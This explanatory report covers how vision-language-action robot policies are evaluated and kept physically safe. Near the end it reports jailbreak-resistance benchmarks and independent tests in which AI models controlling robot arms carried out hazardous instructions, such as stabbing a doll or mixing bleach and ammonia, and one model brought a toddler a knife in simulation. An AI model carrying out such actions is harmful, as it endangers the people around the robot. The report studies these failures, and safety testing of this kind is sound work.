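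Counting only successes also gives the same score to a robot that drops the last plate and one that never moves. Some studies therefore measure partial progress. *A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment* (2026) uses software to estimate from video how much of a task the robot has completed. The videos come from the *RoboDojo* benchmark (Chen et al., 2026). In the tests on real robots, π0.5 got a quarter of the way in 85% of attempts, halfway in 61% and three quarters of the way in 39%, but finished only 17%. GR00T N1.7 got a quarter of the way in 64% and finished fewer than 1%. Such scores help researchers see where policies fail, but a partly finished task is of little value to a customer.

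### How much 20 trials can show

Suppose a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts. Its observed success rate is 90%, but its true rate p, the one it would show over thousands of attempts under the same conditions, could be quite different. The Toyota team starts by treating every value of p as equally likely. After s successes in n attempts, the probability of each value is then proportional to

p^s × (1 − p)^(n−s).

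If a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts, there is a 95% probability that its true success rate is between about 70% and 97%, so it might fail three times in ten or three times in a hundred. With 45 successes in 50 attempts, the same 90% success rate, the range narrows to about 79% to 96%.

Comparing two policies is harder because both results are uncertain. If two policies each have a true success rate of 80% and each makes 20 attempts, their results will differ by four or more successes about one time in six. Comparing many policies adds more chances of a false alarm. Seven policies form 21 pairs, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about one false alarm on average, even if all seven were equally good. The Toyota team uses a stricter threshold when it compares more policies. The team's ranges still apply only to the networks it tested, since training the same design again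 could produce a better or worse network.

Long tasks demand very high reliability. If a policy succeeds at each step with probability 0.99 and one failure ruins the task, its chance of completing 50 steps is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605,

or about 60%. To complete 95% of such tasks, it would need to be about 99.9% reliable at each step. A robot that can recover from mistakes will do better than this calculation suggests. But showing that a policy is even 99% reliable takes about 300 attempts without a failure, by the 3/N rule used earlier for deaths on the road, and few robot studies make that many attempts at one task.

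### Near-perfect scores on LIBERO

Simulation makes it practical to run many attempts, which helped LIBERO become the most widely used benchmark for VLAs. In LIBERO, a simulated arm moves household objects. Researchers usually test models on four groups of ten tasks, with 50 attempts at each task. Leading models now score around 98%. *Dual-Source Latent Memory Weaving for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), for example, reports 97.6%.

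These scores are weak evidence of how a robot would cope with change, because the test tasks use the same instructions, objects and backgrounds as the training tasks, with only slightly different starting positions. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes those differences as too small to see. A policy can score well by memorising where to move the arm.

Zhou and colleagues tested how much the models had memorised by moving and altering the objects, rewording instructions, changing the tasks and replacing the surroundings. OpenVLA and π0 had scored above 90% on the standard tasks, but both fell to 0% when objects were moved. π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of attempts on one group of tasks. When the team moved an object gradually, OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once it was more than 0.2 units from its usual place, while π0.5 still worked at up to about 0.4. If the units are metres,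 as is usual in this simulator, 0.2 is 20 centimetres, a shift that a household robot would have to handle every day. The arm often reached for the place where the object had been in training.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on seven kinds of change, from lighting to camera noise. The table shows success rates for three of the models.

| Model in Fei and colleagues | Original tasks | Camera moved | New starting pose | New lighting | Reworded instruction |
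| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 85.8% | 81.5% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 59.1% | 71.8% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 79.6% | 61.0% |

Some of these changes were large. The camera could be twice as far away as usual, or moved as much as 75 degrees around the scene. Changing the arm's starting pose is more ordinary, but it was the hardest change for most of the models that had done best on the original tasks.

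After the main camera was moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 60% of attempts with a second camera on the robot's wrist and 17% without one. The wrist camera moves with the hand, so its view of the object stays much the same wherever the main camera is.

Two changes together usually lowered success rates more than their separate effects would suggest. Suppose new lighting leaves a policy with 90% of its original success rate and camera noise leaves it with 80%. If the effects were independent, both together would leave 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. In 2,000 trials of each combination with OpenVLA-OFT, Fei and colleagues consistently found lower success rates than this kind of calculation predicts. This matters for use in real homes, which can differ from the training data in many ways at once.

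Much of the weakness came from narrow training data, so developers have been able to reduce it. When Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, its success rate with a moved camera rose from 56% to 93%, but with a new starting pose it rose only from 22% to 30%. Newer models do much better than π0, which averaged 54% on LIBERO-Plus in 2025. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for its own world-action model and 85.7% for π0.5. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports another model that scored 97% on LIBERO and 80% on LIBERO-Plus without extra training. The best models now lose about ten percentage points under these changes.

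### Do the models follow their instructions?

Rewording the instructions had lowered success less than most other changes had. To test whether this was because the models understood language well, Fei's team left the instruction blank. On tasks that involved picking up a named object, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded about as often as before. The team then changed both the instruction and the goal, for example from picking up alphabet soup to picking up tomato sauce in the same scene. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot usually went for the original object.

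Zhou's team got similar results. A robot given the instruction "fdsgfdsgsd" still put the salad dressing in the basket. When the team removed the salad dressing, the arm closed its gripper where the bottle had been.

The likely cause is that, in the training data, the scene alone was usually enough to predict the movements. π0.7's developers tested for this shortcut with their reversed tasks.

However, VLAs do not always ignore language. In *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yin and Zhang (2026) tested VLAs on ten LIBERO tasks that start from the same scene, so a policy needs the instruction to know what to do. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning cut the success rate of SmolVLA, a small open model, from 72% to 4%. VLA-Adapter fell from 98% to 47%, and π0.5 from 93% to 74%.

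They then looked for where VLA-Adapter went wrong. While it carried out a reworded instruction, they replaced only the language model's output to the last block of the action network, using the output that the original wording would have produced. Success rose from 60% to 96%. Other tests showed that the model's response to a rewording was usually closer to the right task than to any other. So the model had largely preserved the instruction's meaning, but its action network was tuned to the signals produced by the original wording.

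Yin and Zhang also gave a modified π0.5 the instruction for the wrong task, and its success at the original task fell from 76% to 3%, so the model was clearly using its instructions. Whether a policy learns to use them seems to depend heavily on whether its training data makes them necessary.

### VLA-GAUGE: new tasks and several changes at once

*VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, October 2026) tested 12 VLAs on 270 simulated scenes that none had trained on. The scenes covered six abilities, from recognising objects to combining several skills, and each model attempted every scene 50 times. Some scenes used the kinds of task, layout and instruction found in LIBERO's training data, and others introduced new kinds. The table shows average success rates.

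| Model in Xiao and colleagues | All scenes | Familiar kinds of scene | New kinds of scene |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5 | 57.0% | 64.1% | 45.5% |
| DeepThinkVLA | 33.6% | 47.2% | 14.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 24.3% | 37.3% | 3.2% |
| SimpleVLA-RL | 8.0% | 12.3% | 0.9% |
| Average of all 12 models | 22.3% | 32.9% | 7.2% |

SimpleVLA-RL had reported 99.1% on LIBERO, and its drop to 8% is the clearest evidence that LIBERO scores are a poor basis for choosing a model. Size was no better a guide, since π0.5, with about 3 billion weights, beat all five models with 7 to 9 billion. Spatial reasoning was the weakest ability overall, at 13%. Nine of the 12 models never succeeded at new kinds of task that combined several skills.

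The time limit made these scores somewhat harsh, because a robot failed if it needed over 10% more steps than the human average.

Xiao and colleagues next applied several changes at once, such as a larger object, a shifted image and random errors in the robot's movements. Their robustness score measures how much of a model's original performance remains. The 12 models averaged 16.5 out of 100 when the changes affected only the robot's starting pose and movements, 8.5 when they also affected the spatial layout, and 2.9 when they affected the images too. The team selected combinations that badly reduced the performance of the two best models, so these figures do not show how models would perform in an ordinary room.

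The team also collected scenes in which every model had failed, created variations of some of them, and trained π0.5 on demonstrations. Its average score rose by 72.4 points on similar scenes kept out of training, though there were only six of these. The gain shows that new examples can repair a known weakness, but not that the model can cope with weaknesses nobody has looked for.

### Driving a wheeled robot

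Most tests of vision-language-action (VLA) models involve robot arms. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Foundation Models Generalize to Mobile Robot Navigation?* (2026), Salimpour and Hazara at Nokia Bell Labs used a simulated wheeled robot instead. They trained GR00T N1.6, π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and ACT to output the robot's forward and turning speeds. The tasks included moving a stated distance, following a line, visiting objects in order and avoiding obstacles.

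GR00T did best under familiar conditions and still succeeded in roughly 70% or more of attempts after a change of scene, camera view or starting place. Other changes were much harder. No model generalised well to distances and angles missing from the training data, although the robot only had to stop within half a metre or five degrees of the target. All of them had trouble with new kinds of target object. Only π0.5 followed the objects in a new order, and it did not always finish the sequence. Once an object left the camera's view, none of the models seemed to keep track of where it was.

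More sensors did not always help. The table shows how often the robot kept moving without a collision in the obstacle tests.

| Sensors in Salimpour and Hazara | GR00T N1.6 | π0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colour camera | 8% | 15% |
| Colour and depth camera | 30% | 30% |
| Colour and depth camera, and lidar | 58% | 8% |

GR00T relied on lidar so heavily that it often crashed or stopped early when the researchers blocked the lidar data. π0.5 did worse with lidar than without it. The models had only ten recordings of each obstacle task and ten of visiting objects in order. That is very little data for learning to use an unfamiliar sensor or to visit objects in any order instructed, so these results are better evidence of how well the models adapt from few examples than of what VLAs can learn. The researchers also ran GR00T on a real robot but show only three trips.

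### Blind trials on real robots

People testing real robots can influence the result without meaning to. If they know which policy is theirs, they may place an object more conveniently or judge a doubtful case more leniently. Conditions also drift during the day as the light changes and parts wear.

The Toyota team designed its trials to prevent this. For each starting arrangement, a computer put the policies in random order, and the operator did not know which one was running. Before every attempt, the operator matched the scene to a reference picture laid over the live camera image. Each policy made 50 attempts per task and condition, totaling 1,800 real trials. Other staff rechecked about a quarter of the recorded attempts and disagreed with the original judgment of success or failure in 2.3% of them.

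The team tested whether earlier training on many tasks helps a robot learn a particular one. It trained a policy on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations from more than 500 of its own tasks and from public collections, then trained it further on one task at a time. It compared the results with policies of the same design trained only on that task.

Pretraining helped on average, both in simulation and on real robots, and it helped most when conditions changed. In simulation, the pretrained policies were clearly better than those without pretraining on three of 16 tasks under normal conditions and on ten of 16 after changes to the scene. They also needed less than 30% as many demonstrations to reach the same performance on difficult new tasks in simulation. On a real robot that set a breakfast table, the pretrained policy did better with 15% of the demonstrations than the policy without pretraining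 did with all of them.

The benefit was less consistent for individual tasks. Pretraining clearly raised the success rate on two of five difficult real-world tasks and partial progress on four. The five tasks included slicing an apple and fitting a brake rotor to a bicycle. In one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, further training after pretraining made the policy worse, and the robot never left its starting position in 89 of 200 attempts. Without training on the specific task, the pretrained policy was generally no better than one that had learned only that task. These findings are more modest than those in most announcements of new robot models, but the evidence for them is much stronger.

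The Toyota trials covered one company's policies in controlled settings. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) compared seven policies at seven academic institutions, all using the same type of Franka arm. Testers chose their own scenes and instructions. Without being told which policies they were running, they ran two one after the other from matching starting positions, scored the progress of each from 0 to 100 and said which they preferred.

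To turn 612 such comparisons into a ranking, the researchers started from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each policy a strength θ:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

If A's strength is greater than B's by 1, for example, A should win 73% of the time. This basic model assumes that every comparison takes place under the same conditions, so Atreya and colleagues added terms for task difficulty and for policies that are unusually good at some tasks. To check the ranking, they ran every policy on every task, 4,284 attempts in all. The ranking from paired comparisons matched those results better than the ranking from a conventional test with fixed tasks at one site.

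A much larger project, *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), followed in autumn 2026, with 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, libraries, food courts and factories. It tested five VLAs and three general AI models on four types of robot, from a cheap single arm to the Unitree G1 humanoid. The general models performed about as well as the VLAs, but no system completed open-ended tasks reliably.

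In a separate part of the study, the VLAs were each trained on 100 demonstrations of every task. GR00T N1.7 performed best on the cheap arm, while π0.5 performed best on the Franka arm and a two-armed robot. Agreement between the rankings on different robots was only 0.24, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The rankings also changed considerably after this training. On the humanoid, no policy completed any of the five tasks, although average progress ranged from 13% to 23%. A buyer therefore has to test a policy on the intended robot after the intended training.

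A policy can rank first and still fail most of the time. In the RoboDojo tests on real robots, π0.5 came first with 29 successes in 170 attempts (17.1%), and the next model had eight (4.7%). The other seven models had at most six successes each, so the order among them could easily be luck.

### Can a simulator predict real results?

Real trials are slow and expensive, so several groups have built simulators to try to reproduce their results. According to the Toyota team, SIMPLER (also called SimplerEnv) adjusts the simulated arm until it responds to commands like the real one, and edits the images to look more like those from a real camera. *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, 2026) presents a way to turn real scenes into simulated ones, which researchers can then vary. Atreya and colleagues caution that even carefully matched simulators offer a limited range of tasks and sometimes fail to reflect real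 performance.

NVIDIA reports that policies rank in much the same order in its RoboLab simulator as in RoboArena's real trials, which makes RoboLab useful for choosing which policies to test on a robot. Success rates may still differ, because a simulator could make every task twice as hard and still rank the policies correctly. According to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, NVIDIA's own Cosmos3-Nano-Policy has overtaken π0.5 and DreamZero on RoboLab. NVIDIA staff run those tests, so blind trials elsewhere would be a valuable check.

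RoboDojo has simulated and real tasks. π0.5 did relatively well in both, with success rates of 9% in simulation and 17% on real robots. InternVLA-A1 was second on the real robots but near the bottom in simulation. Because the two sets of tasks differ and the real successes are few, these results don't settle whether performance in the simulator predicts performance on real robots.

### Are the newest private models better?

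Developers can reply that these studies mostly tested older or open models, often after training on a narrow set of simulated tasks. The newest private models have learned from far more varied data. For instance, π0.7 succeeded at 60% to 80% of new tasks in Physical Intelligence's own tests.

Independent results support part of this reply. The same company's π0.5, which outsiders can download, did much better than the other models in VLA-GAUGE and on RoboDojo's real robots, and it was the only model in LIBERO-PRO that coped at all with moved objects. The Toyota trials also found that varied pretraining makes policies more robust. A successor trained on more varied data has very likely improved further. But π0.5 still failed in 83% of its attempts on RoboDojo's real robots, so even a large improvement could leave a policy far from reliable.

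Independent testers have also evaluated private general models. In RoboColosseum's blind trials, three of these models did about as well as specialised VLAs, and XDOF has measured rapid improvement from one release to the next. These models are a different kind of system from π0.7 and Gemini Robotics, and none of the independent studies described here includes a result for either of those.

Companies could let outsiders test their models blind without publishing them. In RoboArena, the models run on remote servers and the tester receives only a network address, so a company could keep its model on its own computers. RoboColosseum has also offered 10,000 hours of free testing to academic laboratories and partners.

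## Preventing physical harm by learned robots

Most robot benchmarks count finished tasks, so a robot that hits someone while clearing a table still counts as a success. Safety engineers want evidence that a machine won't hurt people before a company sells it, and that evidence is hard to produce for an end-to-end policy.

In a hand-written program, an engineer can find and check the instruction that stops the arm when a person comes within half a metre. A learned policy may also stop for people, but it contains no explicit rule to check, and retraining can weaken the behaviour. Engineers also cannot list what the policy will do in every situation. Even a small colour image, 224 pixels on each side, has 256^150,528 possible values. Nearly all of those images are meaningless noise, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to test. Testing a sample gives limited assurance, because policies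 that do well in one scene often fail once somebody moves the camera or changes the arm's starting pose.

### The fenced industrial robot

A conventional factory robot avoids the problem because its safety doesn't depend on the program that moves it. A fence keeps people out, and opening the gate stops the arm. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised its main standard for such robots, ISO 10218, in 2025. *The new standards for industrial robots*, written for IBF Solutions by Matthias Umbreit of ISO's robotics committee, summarises the changes. The standard requires an emergency stop, a protective stop and a reduced-speed mode of at most 250 millimetres per second. It also sets a default reliability for each function. For the protective stop and reduced speed, this is Performance Level d, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average.

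Suppose a company wanted the policy itself to provide the protective stop, by learning to stop for people. By the 3/N rule used earlier for road deaths, showing this level with 95% confidence would take three million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 340 years for one robot. A thousand robots could do it in about four months, but the count would start again whenever the company retrained the policy.

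A fence protects only the people outside it. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes a worker who entered a robot cell in 2018 to adjust a sensor and asked the operator to restart the robots. The worker watched two cycles, stepped into one robot's area during the third, and died when the arm came down. A household robot can't be fenced off, so engineers surround a learned policy with several protections. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places.

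### Limits on force, speed and workspace

The lowest layer sits between the policy and the motors. If the policy outputs a speed of 1 metre per second and the limit is 0.25, the layer reduces the speed to 0.25. It can also cap the torque in each joint and block commands to move outside a permitted zone. Engineers can certify these limits without understanding the policy, because the limits hold whatever the policy outputs.

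ISO 10218 now includes the rules for robots that work beside people without a fence. One approach, power and force limiting, allows contact but keeps it too weak to injure. According to IBF Solutions, the rules distinguish a hand that the robot clamps from an upper arm that it pushes aside, and they limit pressure as well as force. The same force produces more pressure on a smaller area. A push of 50 newtons produces 5 newtons per square centimetre through a padded surface of 10 square centimetres, but 1,000 newtons per square centimetre through a screwdriver tip of 0.05 square centimetres.

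A fixed force limit is less reassuring for a general-purpose robot, which may pick up a screwdriver at any moment, than for a machine that always uses the same padded gripper. Even a slow, weak arm can spill boiling water on someone. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* recommends connecting the policy both to low-level controllers, which handle collisions and force, and to a reasoning model that can detect other hazards.

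### Filters that replace unsafe actions

A safety filter checks each action that the policy proposes. If the action would take the robot out of a set of safe states, the filter replaces it. For an arm near a person, a state is safe if the arm could still stop before the two touch. The required distance is

S(v) = vT + v²/(2b) + u(T + v/b) + C,

where v is the arm's speed towards the person, T the delay before braking begins, b the braking rate, u the person's speed towards the arm, and C a margin for measurement error. The first two terms give the distance that the arm travels before it stops, and the third gives the distance that the person walks in the same time.

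Suppose the delay is 0.1 seconds, the arm brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the margin is 10 centimetres. At 1 metre per second, the arm needs

0.10 + 0.10 + 0.48 + 0.10 = 0.78 metres.

At half that speed it needs about 0.50 metres. Suppose the arm is moving at 0.5 metres per second, the person is 0.60 metres away, and the policy proposes speeding up to 1 metre per second. The filter blocks this because the arm would need 0.78 metres at the higher speed. A simple filter would then brake, while a less disruptive one would choose the closest acceptable action, here a speed just under 0.7 metres per second. As the person comes closer, the permitted speed falls, reaching zero at 0.26 metres.

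*VLSA* (2025) adds a layer of explicit constraints to a VLA in this way, without retraining it. For machines that can't simply brake, such as a walking humanoid, engineers can use a more general definition of safety: a state is safe if at least one sequence of actions from it avoids harm. Finding all such states is called reachability analysis. Doing this exactly quickly requires too much computation as the number of joints grows.

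The guarantee holds only if its assumptions do. A child running at 3 metres per second covers 0.9 metres in the 0.3 seconds that the arm needs to stop, more than the 0.78 metres in the example. If the camera misses the person, the filter has no distance to check. Waymo's separate check on its cars' paths may have the same weakness. The formula also ignores what the arm is carrying, such as a pan of hot soup that can spill when the arm brakes hard.

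### Training a policy to avoid unsafe acts

Limits and filters leave the policy unchanged, so it may keep proposing dangerous movements that they have to block. Another approach gives each unsafe event a cost during reinforcement learning and trains the policy to

maximise J_reward(θ), subject to J_cost(θ) ≤ d,

where both J terms are expected totals over an attempt and d is the permitted cost. A common method turns the constraint into a penalty and maximises J_reward − λJ_cost, raising λ while the cost is too high.

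The choice of λ can change which behaviour training favours. Suppose a success adds 1 to the score and a collision subtracts λ. A hasty policy succeeds in 95% of attempts and collides in 10%, while a careful one succeeds in 80% and collides in 1%. With λ = 1, the hasty policy scores 0.85 and the careful one 0.79, so training favours the hasty policy. With λ = 2, the scores are 0.75 and 0.78, so it favours the careful one. With λ = 100, both scores are negative, and the robot does best by standing still, which scores 0.

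SafeVLA was an early use of such constraints in training a VLA. *VLSA* agrees that this kind of training improves safety, but argues that nothing enforces a limit once the robot is working. *ShieldVLA* (2026) reports that penalties on expected cost often leave some violations or make the policy too cautious. Its method learns to estimate from camera images which states are safe. It then trains the policy to seek reward inside that region and to recover near its edge, so the two goals don't always compete. A vision-language model supplies the safety scores, so people don't have to label every step. Compared with SafeVLA across five navigation and handling benchmarks, ShieldVLA cut the total safety cost by 57% on average and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points.

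A 57% cut in cost could be a great improvement in a simulator, but the remaining 43% could still be unacceptable in a nursery. The constraint also limits only the average cost, so if d is 0.05 and each collision has a cost of 1, a policy that collides in five of every 100 attempts meets it. And the policy learns to avoid a danger only if that danger, or a similar one, occurred in training.

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) points out that collecting those dangerous examples on real robots is itself risky. A robot that tries unsafe movements during training can hurt someone, whereas a chatbot's harmful sentences may go unread. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a video world model to predict how unsafe an action would be, so the policy can learn from accidents in generated video. What the policy learns then depends on how well the world model predicts contact.

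### Semantic safety

Semantic safety means preventing harm that depends on what objects are and who is nearby. For example, setting a pan on a table is usually harmless, but it is dangerous if the pan is hot and a small child is reaching for the table's edge, even though the robot's arm moves slowly and never comes near the child. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes semantic safety as involving innumerable common-sense constraints, so engineers can't write them all into a filter.

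Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests models on such constraints. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first version, along with "constitutions", written rules that a model can consult before acting. Software generated the rules and amended them where they led to wrong answers. ASIMOV-2.0 added scenarios based on records of real injuries, generated videos of developing accidents, and tasks with physical constraints. In one of Google DeepMind's examples, a model watches a child near an electrical outlet, identifies electric shock as the risk, and estimates the last moment when someone could step in.

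The newer versions test the decisions of a model directing a robot. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic in July. The benchmark measures whether the reasoning model rejects unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when unsure. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2 followed safety instructions and detected nearby people better than its predecessor and other leading models. The model also halted a humanoid when a person approached and resumed work only once the area was clear. Google DeepMind had described an earlier version of this feature as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", so it can't replace a certified protective stop.

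The latest version, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, came out on 10 November 2026. It tests resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that Google measured 99.5% resistance for Gemini 4 Argon. But attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of working, there would be a 63% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts.

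Independent tests of other companies' models are much less reassuring. In RoboHarm, published by the evaluation group Robocurve in September 2026, three models controlled a real pair of robot arms. Testers gave each model five hazardous instructions, 20 times each. These included stabbing a baby doll, pushing a screwdriver into a toaster, and mixing bleach with ammonia. Popular AI's *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (2026) reports 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model refusing one task. That model was Claude Fable 5.1, which attempted the other four tasks every time, judging by the figures in 凤凰网's *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* (2026). GPT-6 Astra attempted 97% of its trials and completed about 60%. The third model, a VLA called MolmoAct2, never refused but completed only 6%, so its lack of skill was the main safeguard against harm.

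A model that recognised the doll might reasonably treat stabbing it as harmless, but that reasoning doesn't apply to the toaster or the chemicals. Robots can also harm people without touching them roughly. Lindahl (2025) reports on research at Carnegie Mellon University in which language models overwhelmingly approved an instruction to take a wheelchair, crutch or cane away from its user.

Refusing bad instructions would not be enough either, because a model may fail to notice that an ordinary action is dangerous. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then in a simulator where the model controlled a robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written version. In the simulator they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler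 a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers chose situations likely to expose failures, so 30% is not an estimate of how often this would happen in a home. For benchmarks like ASIMOV, the results suggest that a good score on written scenarios may be weak evidence of how a model will act when it has to recognise the knife and the toddler for itself.

### Documented accidents

The best-documented injuries involving learned policies are road crashes. Reports about arms and humanoids rarely establish whether a learned policy produced the movement. In June 2026, a humanoid kicked a small child in the stomach during a public show in China. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended". *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* (Kowal, 2026) describes the kick as an accident during a martial-arts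 routine and says that the incident ended well.

Neither account shows that the robot had learned the kick, so the case is weak evidence about learned policies. It is better evidence for keeping robots away from people, since an enforced distance between the robot and the audience would have prevented the injury whether the kick was learned or scripted.

### Standards and law in December 2026

The rules for factory robots would not have covered that show. ISO (2025) limits ISO 10218-1 to industrial environments and excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public. On 7 September 2026, the EU listed both parts of the revised standard as harmonised standards, so regulators now presume that a robot built to them meets the legal safety requirements they cover.

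Balancing robots need different rules because the usual emergency response, cutting the power, can make them fall over. ISO is developing a separate standard for them, ISO 25785-1, which was still a committee draft in June 2026. Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* says that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would end in mid-2028. One way to make such a robot safe is to lower it before anyone reaches it. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes an Agility Robotics humanoid that drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

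ISO 25785-1 will apply only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. Home and commercial service robots come under ISO 13482. By June 2026, a final draft to replace that standard's 2014 edition had reached the approval phase.

The EU's Machinery Directive of 2006 applies until 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation replaces it, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document. The new regulation deals more directly with software, autonomous systems and AI, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

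Under the European Union's original AI Act, a manufacturer might have had to satisfy two sets of technical rules for the same machine. Since July 2026, under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the main requirements for high-risk AI in machinery no longer come directly from the AI Act. The European Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

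The amended law also narrows which AI systems count as safety components to those whose intended purpose, as defined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A network that detects people so that an arm can stop clearly qualifies. A policy that folds laundry probably doesn't, because its purpose is to automate a chore, even though the movements it produces could hurt someone. The general machinery requirements still cover the complete robot. EUROGIP expects the effect of the AI rules to depend on what the Commission writes and how far it adapts them to machines.
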